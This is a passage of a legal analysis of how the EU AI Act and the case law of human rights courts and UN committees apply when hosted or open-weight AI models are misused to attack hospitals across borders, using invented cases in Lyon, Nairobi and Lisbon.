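Amazon announced its Ergo model and released the weights on 1 December, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The United States was the state that could have stopped the release, but it had debated a ban on open weights that summer and decided against one, as Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records. Amazon is not known to have offered hosted access first, so European authorities had no chance to examine the product on their own market before people could download it. Amazon has warehouses, data centres and staff across Europe, which makes it much easier to fine than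 Moonshot, but a fine would not recover the downloaded files.

Of the three releases, Mistral's gave European authorities the best opportunity to act. A rule requiring every developer to offer a powerful model as a hosted service for a fixed period before publishing its weights would create the same opportunity each time, though with foreign developers this would depend on their interest in the European market.

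### The AI Act's rules for open models

The AI Act still applies when a developer gives a model away. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer places a model on the market when it first uploads the files to a public repository for download in the EU. The developer, not the company that runs the repository, is then the provider and has the legal duties that follow.

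The Act exempts providers of some open models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying information to companies that build on the model and, if the providers are outside the EU, appointing a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A separate exemption covers finished AI systems under open-source licences, but Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that it does not apply to high-risk systems.

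For a model to count as open-source under the Act, its developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence that allows only research, or requires an extra permit above a certain number of users, does not meet this requirement, so a model can be free to download without being open-source under the Act. Mistral planned a custom licence for Large 4, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists the company's own licence.

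The licence makes no difference for the most capable models. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's official text, excludes models with systemic risk from the exemption. Their providers also have extra duties under the Act, including reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia chips for roughly two months. If each chip averaged 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a plausible rate for that type, the total was about 2 × 10²⁵. Large 4 is therefore probably above the threshold, although a slower rate could put it below.

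Some of these duties have less effect once the weights are published. A developer that cannot see how people use its model will learn of serious incidents only from victims, the police or the press.

The guidelines also treat people who modify someone else's model as providers if the change significantly affects how general or capable the model is, or its systemic risk. The European Commission's rough measure is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For Large 4, that would mean running Mistral's 4,000 chips for about twenty days.

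Weakening a model's safeguards can take far less computing than the European Commission's threshold for treating someone who modifies a model as a provider. The person who does it would normally fall below that threshold, and the original developer has no control over the altered copy. The Commission calls the threshold indicative, so it could argue that a small but dangerous change makes someone a provider, but it would first have to find that person.

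A developer can also state clearly that its model is not for the EU market. A company that builds the model into a product for European customers then becomes the provider in the developer's place. This rule may deter lawful businesses from using a risky model, but criminals will ignore it.

### Cartoons published in Denmark

The Court has considered a publication in one country that affected people in another. On 30 September 2005 the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten printed twelve cartoons, most of them caricatures of the Prophet Muhammad. Muslim organisations in Denmark reported the paper to the police, but prosecutors decided not to bring charges. Protests and boycotts followed in several countries.

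In *Ben El Mahi and Others v. Denmark* (2006), a man living in Morocco and two Moroccan associations complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Denmark had discriminated against them as Muslims and had permitted the publication. The Court unanimously declared the complaint inadmissible because it found "no jurisdictional link" between the applicants and Denmark, and no act by Denmark abroad that could have created one. It therefore never considered whether Denmark should have restrained the newspaper.

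The Nairobi families would face the same objection if a developer in Paris published a model's weights, because they too would be complaining from outside Europe that a state had let a private company publish something on its territory. The Court relied on where the Moroccan applicants were, and it has since repeated that the gravity of the harm does not create jurisdiction. The families would therefore have difficulty distinguishing their case on the ground that their relatives had died, whereas the Moroccan applicants complained of offence and discrimination.

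The decision is short and predates open-weight models by many years. Unlike a printed cartoon, which is the same for every reader, a model generates new output for each person who runs it. This difference matters more to what a state should regulate than to whom it owes the duty, so it would probably not change the result.

A state may also publish a model itself. Mozilla describes how a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. If a release like this caused deaths, the victims' families might be able to attribute the release to the state, just as the Istanbul authorities were responsible for the waste tip they had set up. Families abroad would still have to establish jurisdiction.

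### Is a release more like an export or a leak?

In *Tugar*, a case about Italian mines sold to Iraq, the European Commission of Human Rights considered the injury too remote from Italy's weak export rules. That reasoning fits an open-weight release better than hosted access, because the developer takes no part in an attack that uses a model downloaded six months earlier. Publishing the weights may therefore weaken a foreign victim's legal claim while making the harm harder to prevent.

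An arms exporter, however, knows the buyer and has a limited number of mines to ship. If officials learn that the buyer is dangerous, they can stop the next shipment. Open weights are available to everyone from the first upload, including people no exporter would accept as customers.

A leak from a chemical plant is a better comparison for when the state must act. Once the chemical is in the river, the state can only limit the damage, so its main duty is to inspect the plant beforehand. On this view, the Court should ask what France did before the weights were published, when it could still prevent the harm.

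The comparison with a chemical leak is misleading in other ways. Chemicals do harm without anyone's help, whereas an attacker must choose to misuse a model. Chemicals also weaken as they spread, while every copy of a model is as capable as the first. Developers publish weights deliberately, usually for good reasons, and most people who download them do nothing wrong. The theft of private weights is much closer to a leak, and the Commission's guidelines require providers of models with systemic risk to report it as a serious incident.

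### How much does a release add to the danger?

A published model adds little if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, so the danger depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The answer varies with the method:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| General ability, average gap (Mozilla, September 2026) | About 4 months |
| Days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Ergo |
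| Cyber ability (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Amazon's own software engineering test (Amazon) | 65.4 for Ergo, 85.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 |

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts how many days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, makes a similar comparison for cyber skills alone, so his figure is the most relevant to hospitals. The gap can be much smaller. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an independent index of general ability, against 58 for the best closed model at the time (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It can also be larger, as on Amazon's longest programming tasks, where Ergo scored 20.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 (Amazon, 2026).

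The delay gives an affected state some warning. If a closed model can break into hospital networks in January, French officials should expect a similar one to be available for download by about August. A government that had read the January results and done nothing by August could hardly claim to be surprised. But hospitals take much longer than that to replace equipment.

Open models may also be less safe than equally capable closed ones. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports similar concerns among researchers. But open models vary widely. In tests by Mistral, its Large 4 model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro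 refused about half.

Refusal rates describe the model as its developer released it. They are weak evidence of how an altered copy will behave, so a court should give them less weight for open models than for hosted ones.

The danger a release adds also depends on which open models already exist. On Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, a model DeepSeek had already released scored 85.7%, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%. An attacker who could not get Kimi could have used DeepSeek's model instead. This makes it harder to show that stopping any one release had a real prospect of reducing the harm. But governments cannot assume they may ignore releases altogether, because the Court rejected a similar argument from Switzerland about its small share of the world's emissions. The argument that attackers have alternatives is also weak for a model well ahead of every other open model.

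### Arguments for publishing weights

Publication lets outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited about five months to test Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, but it could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro as soon as the weights were published. This is an advantage for an affected state that has no power over the developer. Critics can reply that developers could give the weights only to selected laboratories and agencies. That would allow scrutiny with less risk, though the developer would still decide who could examine them.

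Another argument for publishing weights is that it gives users independence. When an American order led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026, every customer lost them. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model is safe from such an order and from a provider's decision to raise prices or withdraw. It can also keep patient records on site. Mistral makes this case to governments and companies, though it has an obvious commercial interest. A hospital could get the same independence from a private copy under contract, but only if a developer agreed to sell one.

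Closed models' safeguards can also hinder defenders, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) reports that a Chinese model helped stop the attack that OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face during tests. Wei concludes that closed models are not inherently safer. One incident can't settle that, but it shows that a ban on open models could leave some defenders worse off.

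Mozilla adds examples from places that large developers neglect. Farmers in East Africa who have no signal use a small model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava leaves. A model this small poses no serious danger to hospitals, so governments can restrict the most capable models without restricting it. The AI Act makes a similar distinction with its category of systemic risk.

The Court has not decided whether Article 10, which protects freedom of expression, covers publishing weights. Developers would have a reasonable case that it does, since researchers use the files to study and share ideas. The Court does not forbid bans before publication, but it examines them with particular care. In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), it accepted temporary orders that stopped newspapers from printing material from the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer, but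 found that the orders breached Article 10 once the book was on sale in the United States, because the information was no longer secret.

By analogy, France could more easily justify delaying the first release of a dangerous model than banning its download in France after the rest of the world had it. Even for a delay, France would need a clear law and evidence of a specific danger. The analogy with published secrets is imperfect, because keeping published weights off French websites might still slow down some attackers, whereas a ban can't make widely known information secret again.

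### What an affected state can still control

After a release, a state where people are in danger has to work through companies and institutions on its own territory:

| Point of control | What the state can require | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting platforms | Removal of a dangerous model or altered version; records of who uploaded it | People keep their copies and can share them elsewhere |
| Cloud companies | Identity checks on customers who rent many chips; preservation of records; closure of an attacker's account | Attackers can rent abroad or buy their own chips |
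| Organisations that run the model | Tests before use; replacement of faulty versions; human checks on medical advice | Works only for organisations that obey the law |
| Likely targets | Secure networks, software updates, offline records and emergency drills | Costs money and cannot stop every attack |

Cloud companies can stop some misuse of the largest open models because these models need expensive hardware. Even the compressed version of Large 4 runs on four of Nvidia's data centre chips, according to Stanciuc. Many criminals would rent these chips, perhaps from a company with servers in France. That company may not be able to see what its customers do, but it knows who pays and can cut off their access. This will not work for smaller models, which run on ordinary computers.

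Organisations that run their own copy of an open model take on work that the provider of a hosted model would otherwise do. If a developer discovers that its model recommends the wrong dose of a drug, the developer can correct a hosted version overnight, but a hospital with its own copy must hear about the fault and install the new version itself. French authorities could require hospitals to name someone responsible for this.

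Protecting likely targets remains the most dependable measure because it works whichever model the attackers use. Hospitals can also use open models to search their own systems for weaknesses. Some of Mistral's customers already use Large 4 this way.

### The attack on Lyon with downloaded weights

In variant C of the invented case, the attackers run their own copy of an open model and patients die in Lyon. The patients are within French jurisdiction, whether the weights came from France or China.

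If the weights came from China, the families' case against France would be much like the one about a model hosted in California. The judges would again look mainly at how well France had protected and warned its hospitals, but also at what it required of cloud companies on its territory. France could not claim, as it might in the Californian case, that it had no way to test the model, because its experts could have downloaded it. But asking the developer to block requests or close accounts would no longer help.

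If a company in Paris published the weights, France would be both the host state and the affected state, because the source of the danger and the victims would both be on French territory. This would be the families' best opportunity to challenge how a state regulates an AI developer. They could ask why no rule had required an independent test before release, or why officials had ignored a test that showed a serious danger.

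Their case would depend on what the authorities knew or should have known on the day of release. France would not be at fault merely because someone later found a use that no reasonable test would have revealed. It could also argue that the attackers would have used Kimi or DeepSeek instead. The families could answer with evidence that the French model was better at this type of attack, or that it was the only one available at the time.

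The argument that the AI Act leaves supervision to the European Commission would be stronger here than in a dispute about hospital security, because EU law may prevent France from setting its own conditions for a release. But if French officials had seen a worrying test result during a three-week preview, they could have asked the Commission to act before the weights were published.

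## After deaths, who must investigate and where can families sue?

After patients die, their families can still ask for an investigation and sue for compensation. The Court has applied the Convention across borders more readily to these claims than to complaints that a state failed to prevent a death.

Stan Storimans, a Dutch photojournalist, died on 12 August 2008 while covering the war in Georgia. In *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had no jurisdiction during the five days of active hostilities, so his family could not hold it responsible for his death. But the court found that Russia had breached Article 2 by failing to investigate the death effectively.

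### A separate duty to investigate

The Court calls the Article 2 duty to investigate deaths "detachable" from the duty to protect life, meaning it can bind a state even if the person died outside its jurisdiction.

The duty to investigate is easier to apply across borders than a duty to prevent harm. The state investigates on its own territory, where it can question a witness or seize a server without another government's consent. It also owes the duty only to the survivors of one event and the relatives of the dead.

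The leading judgment is *Güzelyurtlu and Others v. Cyprus and Turkey* (2019). Three people were murdered in 2005 in the part of Cyprus that the Cypriot government controls, and the suspects fled to the north, which Turkey controls. Cyprus had most of the evidence, the northern authorities had the suspects, and neither side would hand over what it had. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that a state can acquire Article 1 jurisdiction over a complaint about the investigation of a death elsewhere in two ways:

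- Its authorities open their own criminal investigation or proceedings under national law.
- It has opened no investigation, but "special features" of the case connect it to the death.

Either is enough, and both applied to Turkey. The Court declined to define "special features" in advance. Here they included the suspects' escape to northern Cyprus, because the Court did not want the area to become a safe haven for murderers.

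This kind of jurisdiction covers only the investigation. If French prosecutors investigate a death in Nairobi, that does not make France answerable for failing to prevent it.

### Which connections are enough?

*Rantsev v. Cyprus and Russia* (2010) concerned a Russian woman who died in Cyprus, apparently by violence, after traffickers allegedly recruited her in Russia. The Court held that her nationality did not oblige Russia to investigate her death, and that Russia only had to help if Cyprus asked. Cyprus never asked Russia to question two witnesses in Russia, so the Court found that Cyprus, but not Russia, had breached the duty to investigate.

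The same would apply to a French tourist who died in the Nairobi hospital. Her nationality alone would not oblige France to investigate, but French law allows prosecutors to pursue serious crimes against French citizens abroad. If they opened a case, her parents could complain to the Court that the investigation was inadequate.

It is less clear how much prosecutors must do before they have "opened" an investigation. In a later case about a murder in Vienna, Russian officials had made only preliminary checks, and the Court did not decide whether these were enough.

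*Hanan v. Germany* (2021) limits the first rule. In September 2009, Taliban fighters in Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank near Kunduz. Rešlová's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany* reproduces the Court's account of what followed. A German colonel checked repeatedly with an informant, who told him that only insurgents were there, and then ordered American aircraft to bomb the tankers. The bombs killed Mr Hanan's sons, aged 12 and 8. German prosecutors closed their case in April 2010 because they concluded the colonel had not expected to harm civilians.

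According to the guide by the Registry of the European Court of Human Rights, opening that investigation did not create jurisdiction by itself, because the deaths occurred during a military operation outside Convention territory under a United Nations mandate. The Court feared that a different rule would discourage states from investigating their own soldiers. But it found that special features of the case did create jurisdiction, since Germany had to investigate possible war crimes under both international and German law, and Afghan prosecutors had no power over German troops. Mr Hanan still lost because the Court considered the investigation adequate.

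The military exception should not apply to a company in Paris. Suppose its hosted model helped criminals cause the deaths in Nairobi, and French prosecutors investigated the company for manslaughter. The families in Nairobi could probably complain if the prosecutors never looked at the server logs.

If the prosecutors did nothing, the families would have to rely on special features of the case. The evidence and any suspects at the company would be in France, where Kenyan police could not reach them. In *Carter*, the Litvinenko case, the Court relied partly on Russia's refusal to extradite a suspect, which had blocked the British prosecution. But that murder took place in a Convention state, and in *Hanan* Germany already had a specific duty to investigate. The Nairobi case might have neither feature.

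French law also lets victims file a criminal complaint that can lead an investigating judge to open a case when prosecutors decline to act. It is unclear whether an investigation opened this way would satisfy the first rule, because the Court refers to one that the authorities themselves begin.

### When another state asks for evidence

In *Güzelyurtlu*, the Court said that when one Convention state cannot properly investigate an unlawful killing on its territory without another's help, both must cooperate. The investigating state must request help through the proper channels, and the other must answer properly and either help or have a legitimate reason to refuse. Both must make a reasonable effort, but neither has to guarantee a conviction.

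Cyprus made that effort. It sought the suspects' arrest through Interpol and negotiated through United Nations peacekeepers. It had no diplomatic relations with Turkey, so a Cypriot embassy employee in Athens eventually handed the extradition requests to a security guard at the Turkish embassy. The Court accepted this as the only available channel. It also allowed Cyprus to withhold the full case file, because handing it over would in effect have moved the trial to the courts of an entity Cyprus did not recognise. Turkey was in breach for failing to cooperate, according to Matrix Chambers' *Violation of ECHR, art 2 by Turkey in failing to cooperate*.

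In the Vienna murder case, Russia did not answer the Austrian court's request in time. Umar Israilov, a Chechen refugee who had accused the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov's forces of abuses, was shot dead near his home in January 2009. On 24 January 2011, during the trial of three men, the court sent Russia a ten-page request to question five witnesses, including Kadyrov, and asked for at least a preliminary reply by 20 March.

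Russia replied almost a year after that deadline. By then the Austrian court had convicted all three men, and Russia said it was not helping because the trial had ended. In *Israilov v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia could not rely on a reason its own delay had created. The Court found jurisdiction because the request was specific and concerned witnesses, and possibly the killer, in Russia.

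A prompt refusal can also breach Article 2 if the reasons are poor. In *Romeo Castaño v. Belgium* (2019), Belgian courts had refused to surrender a woman whom Spain suspected of taking part in a 1981 murder by the Basque separatist group ETA. They feared that Spain would ill-treat her in detention. The Court accepted that such a risk can justify a refusal, but found that the Belgian judges had relied mainly on general reports, some several years old, and had not asked Spain how it would hold her. Belgium had to examine the risk properly, but did not necessarily have to surrender her.

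The EU's own court has ruled on a similar problem involving convicted people. Belga News Agency's *EU court says Belgium must enforce prison sentences if extradition is refused* reports that if Belgium refuses to send convicted people to Romania or Greece because of prison conditions, it must try to ensure that they are still punished.

These cases would help the families in Lisbon, even though they would probably lose a complaint about how France had regulated the Paris developer. Portuguese investigators could use a European Investigation Order to ask France for the developer's logs. If France failed to respond before the company deleted them, the families would have a strong complaint against France. French officials could not excuse the delay on the ground that the deaths had happened in Portugal.

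### Logs in California

In variant A, the Californian model, France must investigate because the patients died in Lyon. Much of the evidence is also in France, so investigators can find out whether the hospital installed security updates, whether its backups worked and what the ministry knew about the danger. France would still have to examine these things if the United States refused to help.

The developer's logs are harder to obtain. They might show who used the model, what they asked it and whether its safeguards gave a warning. The United States has no duties under the Convention, but France must still ask for the logs. In *Nasr and Ghali v. Italy* (2016), which concerned the CIA's abduction of an Egyptian cleric in Milan, the Court faulted Italy for not seeking the extradition of convicted Americans.

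France and the United States have a treaty on mutual legal assistance in criminal cases, and both are parties to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. French investigators would probably proceed in stages:

- They first ask for the data to be preserved, through a network of contact points that operates day and night. This matters because providers may delete logs after a fixed period.
- They can ask the company to volunteer account details and internet addresses, which American law generally allows it to give to foreign police.
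- For the content of conversations, they normally need the US Justice Department to obtain an order from an American judge. To get a search warrant, it must show probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and the process can take months.

An EU regulation due to apply from 18 August 2026 offers a faster route by letting a French judge order certain online service providers to produce data through a representative in the Union. The deadline is normally ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers communication services and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature, so it may not cover every chatbot. A provider can also object that American law forbids disclosure.

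Investigators have less need for the model's weights. A company would resist handing over files worth billions of dollars, and the US government might object on security grounds. French experts could instead use an ordinary account to test whether the same version of the model could have helped the attackers. This would work only if the developer had not withdrawn or changed that version, so France should ask the company early on to keep it available.

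If investigators identify suspects from the logs, but the suspects are in a third country that will not extradite them, France is not responsible for that refusal. It may still have to consider asking that country to prosecute them. In an earlier case, Georgia refused to extradite two of its citizens to Azerbaijan but mentioned that Azerbaijan could ask it to prosecute them. The Court faulted Azerbaijan for not considering this.

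### What a lawsuit changes

Families can also sue the developer. Article 6 of the Convention protects the right to a fair hearing in civil cases, including the right to bring a claim before a court.

*Marković and Others v. Italy* (2006) arose from the bombing of the Belgrade broadcaster. The survivor and relatives in *Banković* had failed to establish jurisdiction over the attack itself, but other relatives sued Italy for damages in Rome. Italy's highest civil court ruled that Italian judges could not hear a damages claim over an act of war. The Grand Chamber in Strasbourg held that the relatives came within Italian jurisdiction for the purposes of Article 6 when they sued in Italy, even though the bombing happened abroad. They lost on the merits because Italian law gave them no right to compensation for such an act, and Article 6 does not create one.

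The case of South African runner Caster Semenya confirmed how narrow this jurisdiction is. Her appeal to Switzerland's highest court entitled her to a fair hearing there, and in 2025 the Grand Chamber found that the Swiss judges had not examined her case rigorously enough. But her complaints about private life and discrimination fell outside Swiss jurisdiction.

In October 2025 the Court applied the same limit to twenty-one Iraqis who had sued Denmark over alleged ill-treatment during a military operation near Basra. According to the Council of Europe's digest, the Court held that the alleged ill-treatment was outside Danish jurisdiction, though it did examine whether the Danish proceedings had been fair and found that they had.

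A lawsuit in Paris would therefore entitle the Nairobi families to a fair hearing of their claim against the developer, but it would not allow them to ask the European Court of Human Rights whether France should have regulated the company more strictly.

### When must a court accept a foreign case?

A state can limit which cases its courts hear, but not arbitrarily. In *Arlewin v. Sweden* (2016), a television programme had accused a Swedish businessman of fraud. Swedish courts declined to hear his defamation claim because the broadcaster sent the programme by satellite from Britain. The Court found a breach of Article 6 because the programme was Swedish in every respect except its transmission, including its language, intended audience and advertisers, and suing in Britain was not a reasonable alternative.

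In *Naït-Liman v. Switzerland* (2018), by contrast, the Grand Chamber accepted by fifteen votes to two that Swiss courts could refuse to hear a claim over torture abroad. A Tunisian refugee living in Switzerland had sued Tunisia and a former minister over torture he said he had suffered in Tunis in 1992. The Swiss courts refused the case because the events had too little connection with Switzerland. The Grand Chamber found that international law did not oblige states to hear civil claims over torture committed anywhere in the world.

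The Lyon families' case is closer to Mr Arlewin's, although it is less clearly domestic because the developer and its servers are foreign. The hospital and the patients were in France, and the deaths occurred there. A French court would probably breach Article 6 if it refused to hear the claim merely because the model ran in California.

Under French law, a court is unlikely to refuse to hear the families' case. Victims can generally sue where they suffered the harm, and a rule dating from 1804 lets French citizens sue foreign defendants in French courts, even those with no office in France.

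Families would find it harder to win a case than to have it heard. The developer would argue that criminals caused the deaths and that it could not have stopped them. New EU product liability rules, due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and do not reduce a manufacturer's liability because someone else contributed to the harm. But the families would have to show that the model was defective, and no European court is known to have decided whether weak safeguards against misuse make a model defective.

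### Making the developer pay

What a French judgment achieves depends largely on where the developer has assets.

| Order by a French court | Developer with assets in Europe | Developer without them |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over logs or test results | A penalty for each day of delay gives the order force | The company can ignore it, though families can ask an American court to order disclosure |
| Pay compensation | Families can have bank accounts seized, or money that customers owe the company | They need an American court to enforce the judgment |
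| Change the model or stop offering it in France | Daily penalties again | The order has little force, but French companies that distribute the model may have to comply with orders of their own |

A French subsidiary and its Californian parent are separate companies, so a French court normally can't seize the subsidiary's assets to pay the parent's debts. It can, however, allow the families to seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary.

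Judges in California and most other American states can enforce foreign judgments for compensation, unlike fines such as Clearview's. A judge in California could still refuse if the French proceedings had been unfair or the developer had too little connection with France. The families would have a better chance of enforcement if the company had sold its model to French customers than if the only link to France was the families' nationality. They could avoid the need to enforce a French judgment by suing in California, where the developer is based, but an American judge might decide that France was the more suitable place for the trial.

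The families in Nairobi could more easily sue a Paris developer than bring a human rights complaint against France, because they would not have to show that France had any control over the patients. EU law lets claimants sue a company based in France in the French courts wherever they live, and the court may not turn them away because Kenya would be more convenient. The court would normally apply Kenyan law to the company's liability, since the deaths happened in Kenya. The families would still have to pay lawyers in a foreign country and prove what the model had done, perhaps from logs that only the company holds.

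## Do other human rights treaties bind the states where most large developers are based?

The families in Lyon could sue the developer in California, but a judge there would examine the company's conduct, not whether the American government should have regulated it. The Strasbourg Court has no power to examine American regulation either. Other human rights treaties bind the United States and China, and some of the bodies that supervise those treaties take a wider view than the Strasbourg Court of which people abroad a state must protect.

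### What the United States and China have accepted

The nearest worldwide equivalent of the Convention is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant), a United Nations treaty from 1966. Its Article 6 protects the right to life. A state that signs such a treaty shows that it intends to join, but it takes on the treaty's duties only when it ratifies.

| Treaty | United States | China |
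|---|---|---|
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Ratified in 1992 | Signed in 1998, not ratified |
| American Convention on Human Rights | Signed in 1977, not ratified | Cannot join |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | Signed in 1995, not ratified | Ratified in 1992 |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Signed in 2024, not ratified | Not signed |

These positions are not known to have changed as of early December 2026. The Covenant therefore binds the United States but not China, although China accepts that it still applies in Hong Kong and Macau.

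Ratification gives victims abroad little direct help. The UN Human Rights Committee, the 18 independent experts who supervise the Covenant, reviews reports from each state and last reviewed the United States in October 2023 (*Concluding observations on the fifth periodic report*, 2023). But the United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee, and China has not accepted the similar procedure for children. When the United States ratified the Covenant, it also declared that American courts cannot enforce the rights in it without further legislation, so a family from Lyon could not rely on them in California.

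The United States has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty like the European one. But it belongs to the Organization of American States, whose Inter-American Commission on Human Rights considers complaints against the country under a 1948 declaration. The US government does not regard that declaration as binding. In a case about people detained by US forces in Grenada, the Commission held that a state must respect the rights of people abroad who are under its agents' control.

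### Control over the source of the harm

In 2016 Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention, about large construction projects in the Caribbean that could damage the sea and harm people in neighbouring countries. In Advisory Opinion OC-23/17 (2017), the court rejected Colombia's suggestion that states party to a regional treaty on marine pollution have human rights duties throughout the area the treaty covers, because being in that area does not place a person under any state's authority.

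The judges looked instead at where the damage begins. People harmed by an activity in another state are within that state's jurisdiction if it has effective control over the activity and a causal link connects what happened on its territory with the harm to their rights. They reasoned that this state is "in a position to prevent" the damage.

France's power over the company in Paris could satisfy the Inter-American Court's control-over-source test, whereas the Strasbourg case law would require the families in Nairobi to show that France had power over the patients. However, the Inter-American Court described jurisdiction over people abroad as exceptional and confined the duty to significant damage.

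The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted the test in *Sacchi and Others v. Argentina* (2021). Sixteen children from around the world had complained that Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey were doing too little about climate change. The Committee held that Argentina had effective control over its emissions because it could regulate their sources and enforce the rules. The state did not have to own the factories or direct what they did.

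The Committee also required that the state could reasonably have foreseen the harm when it acted or failed to act. Argentina had known about climate change for decades and had signed treaties on it. The children described asthma worsened by wildfire smoke, repeated malaria, and rising seas that could make the Marshall Islands uninhabitable. The Committee accepted that the children were within Argentina's jurisdiction but rejected the complaint because they had not tried the Argentine courts, where Argentina said the fees would be less than 50 US cents.

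The UN Human Rights Committee took a similar approach in General Comment 36 (2018), its interpretation of the right to life. Under paragraph 63, a state owes this right to everyone whose enjoyment of it is under the state's "power or effective control", including people abroad whose lives the state's activities affect in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". Under paragraph 22, a state must also take appropriate measures to ensure that companies based on its territory do not directly and foreseeably undermine the right to life of people elsewhere.

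The lead author was Yuval Shany, the lawyer whose functional theory of jurisdiction would give people abroad the broadest protection. According to the record of a UN Human Rights Committee (2017) meeting, an earlier draft used his full formula, which also required the effect to be significant. The final text omits "significant", but the omission makes little difference when people have died.

Two courts returned to the subject in July 2025, in opinions on climate change. The Inter-American Court recognised a right to a healthy climate and required heightened diligence from states, including when they supervise companies. This clarified what a state must do where the harm originates, but only for the climate. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, accepted that human rights treaties can apply outside a state's territory, but left open whether people harmed by emissions from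 another state are within the emitting state's jurisdiction.

None of these texts would give the Lyon families a binding ruling against the United States. The Inter-American opinions are advisory and interpret a treaty that the United States has not ratified. General Comment 36 is a non-binding interpretation of a treaty that does bind the United States. *Growing Importance of Human Rights Treaty Bodies in Environmental Dispute Resolution* lists the lack of legal force as one weakness of UN committеe decisions, and the committees' follow-up procedures and wide membership as strengths.

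### The American objection

Article 2 of the Covenant guarantees its rights to everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". Since 1995 the United States has held that a person must meet both conditions, while the Committee holds that either is enough. On the American reading, the United States owes the patients in Lyon no duties under the Covenant, however much control it has over the developer, and paragraph 63 rests on a mistaken premise.

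The ordinary meaning of "and" supports the United States' position, as does some of the drafting history. The American delegation under Eleanor Roosevelt proposed the reference to territory partly to avoid promising rights to people in countries the United States had occupied after the Second World War. The drafters of the American Convention, by contrast, removed a similar reference.

The strongest argument against the American reading is that it would let a state do abroad what it may not do at home. In 1981 the Committee found Uruguay responsible after its agents seized a woman in Brazil. In an internal memo that became public in 2014, the State Department's legal adviser acknowledged that the International Court of Justice, the Committee and several close allies had questioned the American reading. That reading has nevertheless remained the official US position.

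A lawyer who rejects the American position could still doubt that the Covenant protects the patients in Lyon. Uruguayan agents physically held the woman in Brazil, but no American official had any contact with the patients. Paragraph 22 goes much further than that case.

Just Security, a legal journal, points out that the American objection concerns treaties. The United States recognises that customary human rights law, which binds states without a treaty, can apply abroad. Custom would bind China too. However, the clearest customary rule on the right to life is that a state's own agents must not kill arbitrarily. It is much harder to show that states accept a customary duty to regulate companies to protect foreigners.

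### Why Strasbourg and the UN committees disagree

The treaties' wording does not explain the disagreement, since the Convention on the Rights of the Child protects each child "within their jurisdiction" and Article 1 of the European Convention uses the same phrase. The UN committee found that the phrase covered children thousands of kilometres from Argentina, but in *Duarte Agostinho* the Strasbourg Court required the state to have control over the person, because it feared that states' duties would otherwise have no limit.

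*Sacchi* shows that this fear was reasonable. Argentina produces a small share of the world's emissions, yet the committee accepted that Argentina had jurisdiction over children on several continents. The requirements of causation, foreseeability and significant harm excluded none of the sixteen children. By the same reasoning, almost any child could come within the jurisdiction of almost any industrial state.

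The test also makes a court examine causation before it has decided whether it can hear the case. Strasbourg judges normally leave causation until they consider whether the state broke its duty.

The control-over-source test has the advantage of placing the duty on the state that can do most about the danger, and that state can fulfil it without sending officials abroad. The test might also be easier to limit for AI than for the climate, because every country emits greenhouse gases but only a few have companies that build the most capable models. Those few states would still have to protect an enormous number of people.

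### A model in California and patients in Lyon

If the United States accepted the test and the families complained that it had failed to regulate the developer, they would have little trouble showing control. In *Sacchi*, control meant the ability to regulate an activity and enforce the rules. The American order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide, shows that the US government has that ability. The developer's private status makes no difference, since most of Argentina's emissions did not come from the government either. If the developer had published the weights, American control would have ended with the release.

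Causation is a bigger obstacle. Greenhouse gases warm the atmosphere regardless of intent, but a model harms a hospital only if someone uses it to attack the hospital or the model acts on its own. The American government would argue that the criminals' decision to attack makes the effect of the company's business indirect, much as the European Commission of Human Rights reasoned about the Italian mines in Iraq.

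The families could reply by citing General Comment 36 itself. In it, the UN Human Rights Committee expects states to protect people from foreseeable killings by criminals and to keep potentially lethal weapons from spreading to unauthorised people. The Committee also lists massive cyberattacks on essential services among the disasters states should prepare for. A third party's crime can therefore fall within the duty to protect life. But the Committee does not say in these passages when a crime abroad is a "direct" result of a company's activity at home, and no known decision applies paragraph 22 to the misuse of an AI model.

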